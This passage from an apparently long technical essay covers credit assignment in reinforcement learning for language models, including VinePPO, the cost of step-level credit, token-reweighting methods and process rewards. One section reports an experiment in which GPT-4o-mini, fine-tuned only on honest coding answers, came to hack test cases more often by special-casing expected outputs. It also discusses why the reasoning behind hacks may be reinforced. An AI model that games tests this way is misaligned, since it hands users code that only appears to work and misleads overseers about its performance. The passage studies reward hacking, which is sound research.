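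Accurate credit assignment could produce this inconsistency. Once a derivation has ended in −11, writing 10 has a positive true advantage if 10 is the right answer. The model may reach 10 another way, such as by guessing from the image, and the outcome reward favours whichever route is right more often. Only about a third of the inconsistent responses at step 140 were right, well below the overall accuracy, but their final answers could still have been right more often than the conclusions they replaced.

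The reward seems to matter. When Jia and colleagues kept the same data and algorithm but added a reward that ranked the correct responses by the quality of their reasoning, inconsistency didn't rise. The 7-billion-parameter model gave fewer correct but inconsistent answers than the 3-billion-parameter one, but the rate still rose in both.

### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

A reward that catches every bad answer might still reinforce the reasoning habits behind bad answers. The best-known experiment on this is *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025), which gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases in the prompt, including one incorrect test. Code could pass every test only by special-casing, which means returning the expected output for one particular input instead of computing it, and the experiment counted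 this as a hack.

To generate the training data, they added a system prompt telling the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and warning that it wouldn't otherwise receive a reward. With this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected ones that weren't hacks, and used a language model to filter out any remaining hacks. They then checked by hand and removed two or three hacks that the filter had missed. This left 146 honest answers with their reasoning.

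Finally, they deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers, each paired with only its problem. The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on held-out problems from the same dataset.

The main control also trained on honest answers but kept the system prompt in place, and hacking fell. Since both models had learned only from honest answers, the change in the prompt caused the difference. Training on honest answers with the prompt removed produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. A commenter objected to this comparison because ordinary training kept the instruction to hack, so the model could learn to hack only when told to.

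In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, 50% of the reasoning traces for honest answers mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one trace, the model identifies a test that expects the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. It considers adding a condition to satisfy the test, then writes a correct function. Most traces were less suspicious, and the researchers considered seven of ten randomly chosen traces innocent.

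They conclude that training reinforced reasoning about hacks, and that this habit lasted longer than the honest endings did. A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose that without the system prompt the model discusses the tests 20% of the time, and hacks in 40% of those cases and 10% of the others, or 16% of the time overall. If training raises discussion of the tests to 50% and lowers the hacking rate after such discussion to 30%, the overall rate rises to 20%. If the hacking rate after such discussion falls to 20% instead, the overall rate falls to 15%. So hacking can increase, but only if the model learns the reasoning faster than the honest ending.

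The results for other models fit this account. Training on the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Those two models may already have reasoned about tests a great deal, in which case the honest endings would be most of what they had left to learn. In every model, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

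### Other explanations for the increase

Readers of the experiment proposed several alternative explanations. One was that some hacks might have slipped through the filter, but the dataset was small enough to check by hand. The researchers also saw the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from text that contains no visible sign of it. This works best when the text came from the same base model as the one being trained. Subliminal learning may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, but it can't be the full explanation, because the data also led to more hacking than the control in other models.

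A third possible explanation is that the filter removed the problems that invite hacking. On the remaining problems, talking about the tests might be the most hack-like thing a model could do, so the data would still favour hacking. This explanation is less likely because the ten samples per problem often included an honest answer, even where hacks were common.

The researchers could test whether the reasoning caused the increase by training on the code alone. Several commenters proposed this, and one guessed that the increase would mostly vanish. Until someone reports the result, the reasoning is the most plausible explanation but not an established one, because the deleted instruction might also have left traces in the code.

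Alex Turner, who mentored the project, sees the result as support for the view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. One commenter argued that training on a line of reasoning clearly makes that reasoning more likely, but that the gradient could do this through a different internal computation from the one that first produced the text. The experiment is evidence that training reinforces the text of the reasoning, but only weak evidence that it reinforces the original computation.

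It is also only indirect evidence about on-policy policy gradients. The method was supervised training on text the model had written under a different prompt, so the scores no longer average to zero. In the example above, if half the training texts discuss the tests and the model would do so 20% of the time, the average push toward discussing them is $0.5 - 0.2 = +0.3$, whether or not discussing them helps.

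On-policy training with the same perfect labels would instead discourage discussing the tests. If only honest answers earn a reward of 1, the success rate is 60% after discussing the tests and 84% overall, so discussing them has a true advantage of −0.24 and gets an average push of $0.2 \times (-0.24) = -0.048$. The habit could still grow if reading the tests closely also helped the model write correct code, because its net advantage might then be positive. It could also grow by chance or through shared parameters. ariana_azarbal and colleagues say that their altered prompts are almost certainly not why frontier models hack.

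### What varied tasks can remove

A varied training set can include cases where a shortcut fails. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a fraction $m$ of the training problems are like the new ones. The shortcut then succeeds on a fraction $0.7 - 0.5m$ of the training set, which is below the sound method's 60% once $m$ exceeds 20%. But this assumes the model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart. If it can, training may only restrict where it uses the shortcut, as with the quirks discussed earlier, and problems of a third kind might still trigger it.

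In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running code. They added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, then tested the model on maths problems with and without it. When the cue was a label resembling a web-index entry, the model searched the web on 40.1% of school arithmetic problems with the label and 0.9% without it. During training, the model had earned the same reward whether it searched because of the label or because the question was factual.

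They then varied how reliably another cue, an instruction to put the answer between tags, went with factual questions.

| Cue-bearing training questions suited to search | Extra searches on harder maths | Extra searches on school arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut persisted with 20% counterexamples, but a larger share removed it. One reason may be that a needless search is not penalised if the model ignores the result and still answers correctly, so each counterexample only weakly discourages searching. Yang and colleagues trained for only 30 steps, with one run per setting, so the sharp change between 80% and 70% may not be typical. Cues suggesting code produced no comparable habit on the maths problems. The model hardly improved at those problems, so it had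 little successful tool use to associate with the cues.

Other 2026 experiments hold the amount of data fixed and vary the number of problem types. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 problems of one type with training on 5,000 from each of four types. The model trained on the varied set did better on mathematics, which neither set contained, and avoided overfitting to easy programming problems. Its single-try accuracy on programming was slightly lower, but it solved more problems when allowed ten tries.

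The benefit is smaller elsewhere. In *Forge* (2026), which trains models on optimization problems, training on ten tasks gave a score of 53.6 on unfamiliar tests, even with 3.3 times less data per task than training on three tasks, which gave 53.0. The 0.6-point difference is weak support for the paper's conclusion that diversity matters more than quantity. *CUA-Gym* (2026) found a modest gain from training computer-using agents in 80 environments instead of 10, but it trained them to imitate a stronger model, so the result doesn't test reinforcement learning.

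The kind of variety also matters. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) trained robot policies on eight tasks that varied either the scene or the object. Policies trained on varied scenes did 6.6 points better than the others in unseen scenes, while those trained on varied objects did 9.4 points better with unseen objects. Training on many new maths topics may therefore do little against a shortcut that depends on the answer format if that format never changes.

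In the simulated environment of *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), a small amount of task diversity helped agents learn a sequence of new task distributions, but a large amount made it harder. These agents weren't language models, so the same limit may not apply to RLVR.

This variety does not help against a flaw in a shared checker. In the train puzzles, renaming the trains removed the incentive to list names without adding new kinds of puzzles.

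## Whether finer credit improves learning and generalization

If uniform credit mainly reinforced incidental steps in successful rollouts, crediting the right steps should improve results on unseen problems. Researchers have tried this in several ways, and most report gains over uniform credit after the same number of updates. Finer credit could produce these gains by making each update less noisy, as larger batches would, or by changing which habits the model learns and so how well they generalize to new problems. The gains may not justify the extra compute, since some methods generate ten times as much text for each update.

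### Estimating a step's value from continuations

A language model can resume from any partial text. A developer can therefore estimate a position's value by generating several continuations from it and counting how many succeed. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, built a training method on this idea. They split each rollout into reasoning steps, sample $K$ continuations from each boundary between steps, and calculate

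$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{step}} = \hat{V}(s_{\text{after}}) - \hat{V}(s_{\text{before}})$$

where $R_k$ is the reward of continuation $k$. Every token in the step gets the same advantage. The model doesn't train on the continuations, which serve only to measure the step.

One of their examples asks for $a/b$ when $(2-7i)(a+bi)$ is purely imaginary. The model starts with a 40% chance of success.

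| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage from continuations | Uniform advantage, $b=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces that it will expand the product | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Expands the product | 1.0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Notes that the real part must be zero | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Writes $2a+7b=0$ | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Solves for $a/b$ | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Only the expansion changed the chance of success, so it gets all the credit. Most steps in their samples were like the other four, with little or no effect.

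The estimates are themselves noisy. With nine continuations, the number Kazemnejad and colleagues normally used, an estimate of a true value of 0.4 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/9} \approx 0.16$. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.23, so a step that doesn't change the true value can easily receive a credit of +0.2 or −0.2. These errors average out over many rollouts because the estimate is unbiased for any number of continuations $K$.

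### VinePPO's results

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared their method with a carefully tuned version of PPO, changing only the value estimates. PPO's critic barely beat chance at picking the best of five next steps, so the comparison measures the effect of more accurate step values. All methods trained on 64 rollouts per question, not counting the continuations. The table shows test accuracy on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

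| Model and test | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. Even so, VinePPO matched PPO's best MATH accuracy in a third of PPO's running time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger.

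Much of the benefit seems to come from lower noise. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH rose from 19.9% with one continuation per boundary to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. One continuation already gives an unbiased estimate, so more help mainly by making it more precise.

At the same training accuracy, VinePPO also achieved higher test accuracy than the other methods. This held for both models and both datasets, and it is the most direct evidence that finer credit affects what a model learns as well as how fast it learns.

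Lower noise could explain this result too. Training went over each question eight times, which gave the model repeated chances to learn quirks of its lucky answers, and a less noisy update reinforces fewer of them. GRPO with much larger groups might therefore show the same improvement, but GRPO got no extra rollouts to match VinePPO's continuations. The test questions also came from the same datasets as the training questions, so a habit that works throughout MATH but nowhere else would have raised both scores.

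### What the continuations cost

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the compute used for continuations would be more useful elsewhere. They did 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and specified the main comparisons for each study in advance. They tested step rewards only on the Qwen models.

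Singh and colleagues' main version of step credit cuts each rollout at five fixed positions and samples four continuations from each cut. It then adds the change in estimated value across each segment to the GRPO advantage of the tokens in that segment. Each rollout needs 20 continuations, which are on average about half as long as a full rollout, so they add about ten rollouts' worth of text for every rollout the model trains on. Continuations therefore make up about $10/11 \approx 91\%$ of all generated tokens, which matches the share the researchers measured.

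With Qwen2.5-1.5B on difficult MATH problems, the result depended on what they held equal:

- After the same number of updates, step credit led plain GRPO by 1.5 percentage points.
- After the same number of generated tokens, it trailed by 14.3 points, because GRPO had made 584 updates and step credit only 50.
- After the same training time, it trailed by 7.8 points.

The deficit is smaller when measured by training time than by tokens, because hardware can generate many continuations at once and the model never trains on them. With the same number of tokens, plain GRPO trained for about three times as long.

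Using fewer continuations reduced the deficit but didn't eliminate it. The next table compares versions of step credit with plain GRPO. Its first two columns come from a repeat of the experiment with twelve new random seeds, so the top figure differs slightly from 14.3. The last column comes from a separate study with longer answers, in which every method trained for as long as GRPO took to use up its token budget.

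| Continuations per cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time, short runs | Equal training time, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 | −3.3 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 | not tested |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 | −1.1 (not significant) |

A learned critic avoids the continuations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple one on the model's internal states and tested two ways of using it. With the same number of tokens, one version finished 0.4 points behind GRPO, a difference that could be chance, and the other finished 0.7 points ahead. Fitting the critic increased training time by almost a quarter, and with the same training time both versions trailed GRPO, by 1.2 and 0.7 points.

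VinePPO saved time relative to PPO, which has to train a large critic, so these results don't necessarily conflict with that finding. Singh and colleagues also tested an adaptation of VinePPO. It finished 1.1 points behind GRPO in the longer runs, although the two were about even at the adaptation's own, shorter training time. The adaptation used neither VinePPO's nine continuations at every reasoning step nor its initial fine-tuning on the task, so it doesn't refute the original result.

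The experiment also used short answers. In the main comparison, a limit of 380 tokens cut off 73% of the initial attempts, so every model partly learned to finish within the limit. When the limit was 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points. Longer rollouts could favour step credit further. With five cuts and four continuations per cut, the overhead is about ten rollouts' worth of text at any length, while the noise from uniform credit grows with length. Results from answers of a few hundred tokens can't establish whether reducing that noise would justify the overhead for agents that write tens of thousands.

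Sampling continuations only where a decision seems likely to matter also saves compute. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents. It selects segments of a trajectory, compares the success rates of continuations from the start and end of each, and adds credit to segments that raised the success rate. Tokens in segments that lowered it keep the trajectory's ordinary advantage, so a harmful segment in a successful trajectory still gets positive credit.

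For small models and short answers, the evidence is against spending most of the compute on continuations. Singh and colleagues did better by choosing questions that the model was likely to answer correctly about half the time, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points for one model and 0.8 for another with the same number of tokens. These gains came mostly from faster early learning, since plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the same accuracy.

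### Agreement with the true gradient

Before a full training run, a developer can check whether step credit at least points the update in the right direction. Singh and colleagues isolated the part of the update that no reweighting of whole rollouts could produce, and compared it with the same part of a separate estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy. The average cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 means the directions match exactly. When they shuffled the step credit within each rollout, the similarity fell to about zero, so the agreement depended on crediting the right steps.

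Training didn't improve accordingly. In a separate comparison over 32 updates, a small weight on step credit gave accuracy within 3 points of plain GRPO, while a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. With the large weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% even though the cosine stayed above 0.96.

A cosine measures direction but not distance. The true gradient gives the best direction for a very small step from the current model, but a large step in that direction can still do harm. In the runs with the large weight, the model's entropy nearly tripled, and its KL divergence from the starting model ended about 30 times as high as in the runs with small weights. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with optimizing the step reward too hard.

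The cosine also leaves out noise and cost. Singh and colleagues therefore calculated a second measure, the gradient efficiency of an update $u$:

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\langle u, h\rangle\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the estimated true gradient. For a smooth objective, this is proportional to the largest expected improvement from one plain gradient step. With four continuations per cut, step credit was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update but only 0.145 times as efficient per generated token. The second figure correctly predicted that step credit would lose at equal tokens. As a forecast of final accuracy, though, the measure was too optimistic by 0.8 to 1.8 points for every kind of step credit they checked, which is as large as the gains a developer would hope to detect.

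More precise step values would have helped little. In a second set of measurements, increasing the continuations per cut from one to sixteen raised efficiency per update only from 1.55 to 1.69 times that of GRPO. Most of the remaining noise must come from other sources, such as the choice of questions and the model's sampling. The method also adds step credit to GRPO's uniform advantage instead of replacing it, so the noise from uniform credit remains in the update. The figures therefore understate what exact token advantages could achieve on their own.

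### Reweighting tokens

An approach that uses less compute keeps GRPO's single advantage for the whole rollout and multiplies it by a different weight for each token. Researchers disagree about which tokens should get more weight.

Wang and colleagues, who identified planning phrases and described a shift from learning calculation to learning strategy, give those phrases extra credit. Their method, HICRA, changes the advantage of a planning token to

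$$\hat{A} + 0.2\,|\hat{A}|$$

HICRA gives planning phrases 20% more credit in a successful rollout and 20% less blame in a failed one. Across six mathematics tests, it beat GRPO by an average of 4.1 points with Qwen3-4B-Base but by only 0.5 points with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it scored lower than GRPO on two of the tests.

Other methods estimate how much a piece of text influences the answer. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* introduces OAR, which replaces one token at a time with a blank and measures how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change. Tokens with more influence get more weight, and the weights within a rollout average 1. On two 7-billion-parameter models, OAR's average scores were 2.4 and 2.2 points higher than GRPO's. A version that estimates every token's influence in a single backward pass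 kept most of this gain. Random weights gave no improvement over GRPO.

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, blank out whole calculations or sentences and give more weight to those whose removal makes the answer less likely. On school arithmetic, this improved three models by 0.8 to 1.1 points. Random weights made little difference on average, and inverted weights lowered accuracy in all three models. The method increased training time by 32% to 74% and gave no consistent benefit on programming, where correctness rarely depends on one calculation.

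*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) presents CSCR, a method that *lowers* the weight of sensitive tokens. It recalculates each token's probability in a rollout after telling the model that the solution is correct and brilliant, and again after telling it that the solution is wrong and terrible. Tokens whose probability changes a lot in either case lose up to 20% of their weight before rescaling. CSCR beat GRPO in all ten comparisons, by an average of 4.7 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.1 points with a 4-billion-parameter one.

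| Method | Tokens whose share of the credit rises | Average gain over uniform credit |
|---|---|---|
| HICRA | Planning phrases (in successes) | 0.5 to 4.1 points |
| OAR | Tokens that change the answer when blanked out | 2.2 and 2.4 |
| Khandoga and colleagues | Spans that make the answer less likely when blanked out | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| CSCR | Tokens that praise or criticism hardly affects | 2.1 and 4.7 |

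The gains aren't comparable across rows, because the models and tests differ.

OAR measures how sensitive the answer is to a token, while CSCR measures how sensitive a token is to a verdict on the answer. The two methods therefore contradict each other less directly than the word "sensitive" suggests. In CSCR, the most sensitive tokens were often words such as "But", "Wait" and "Therefore", and the least sensitive were often digits and mathematical symbols, so both methods may shift credit toward calculations.

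HICRA is harder to reconcile with CSCR, because planning phrases often contain the kind of connecting words whose weight CSCR reduces. CSCR's own tests also cast doubt on whether the weight of sensitive tokens needs to be reduced. *Raising* it by a similar amount also beat GRPO, though by less, while lowering it strongly made training collapse. Some of the gain may therefore come from an effect that doesn't depend on picking the right tokens. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Credit Assignment for RLVR on Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Geometry*, also report gains with a different rule, which weights tokens by how unusual their internal representations are among rollouts with the same outcome.

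None of these weights measures a token's true advantage. Blanking out a calculation shows whether the model relies on it once it has been written. But if the model would have gotten it right anyway, the calculation's true advantage is close to zero, no matter how much the answer depends on it. Positive weights also change the size of the credit but not its sign, so training still makes a mistaken step in a successful rollout more likely.

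Weights can also introduce a bias that GRPO doesn't have. In the earlier example, the model writes "Now" or "So" with equal probability after choosing a good method, and rollouts that reach this point have an average advantage of +0.3. Suppose "Now" gets a weight of 1.2 and "So" gets 0.8. The average push on "Now" is then $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times (1.2 - 0.8) = +0.03$ instead of zero, and sampling more rollouts doesn't remove this bias.

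HICRA's bonus has a similar effect. Suppose a model that succeeds half the time writes a planning phrase in half its rollouts, and the phrase has no effect on success. With a baseline of 0.5, the bonus is always 0.1, so the phrase gets an average push of $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = +0.025$. GRPO without rescaling would give the same push to a phrase that raised the success rate by 10 points. Some of HICRA's gains may therefore come from a built-in preference for planning, which could be useful on hard mathematics, rather than from more accurate credit.

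### When the training reward is the problem

Exact step values would still reward a shortcut that works in training, just as a perfect critic would. Finer credit could make the model adopt the shortcut sooner, because with less noise the model is less likely to shift by chance toward a sounder method. Weighting tokens by influence wouldn't help either. If a model solves the train puzzles by listing the eastbound trains, its answer depends on that list, so the list would probably get extra weight.

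To find out whether finer credit favours general strategies over shortcuts, researchers would have to train models with finer and coarser credit to the same training reward, then test them on problems where a known shortcut fails. VinePPO does compare methods at equal training accuracy, but the same shortcuts would probably still work on its test problems.

Rewarding individual steps can counter a shortcut because it changes what the model has to do to earn the reward. Zhang treats process reward models as dividing the final reward among the steps. This description fits a grader that estimates how much each step improves the chance of a right answer. But a grader that checks whether each step is valid adds information that the final answer doesn't contain, so it could penalize a shortcut that happens to succeed.

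Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared a process reward with a final-answer reward by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic. The process reward was the share of a rollout's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution. The model trained on it got 63.7% of test problems right, compared with 53.8% for the model trained on final answers. But the process reward was one number per rollout, so every token in a rollout got the same advantage. The gain of almost 10 points is therefore evidence that a more informative reward helps, but it doesn't show that finer credit does. The process reward also required worked solutions, which ordinary RLVR doesn't need.

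Training on the process reward alone produced fewer logically valid solutions than training on final answers (22% versus 40% on 45 test questions), although the paper's abstract describes the opposite. The process-trained model's solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions, often because they added or repeated steps. A mixed reward, weighted 90% on steps and 10% on the answer, gave 61.1% accuracy and valid reasoning in 60% of the solutions.
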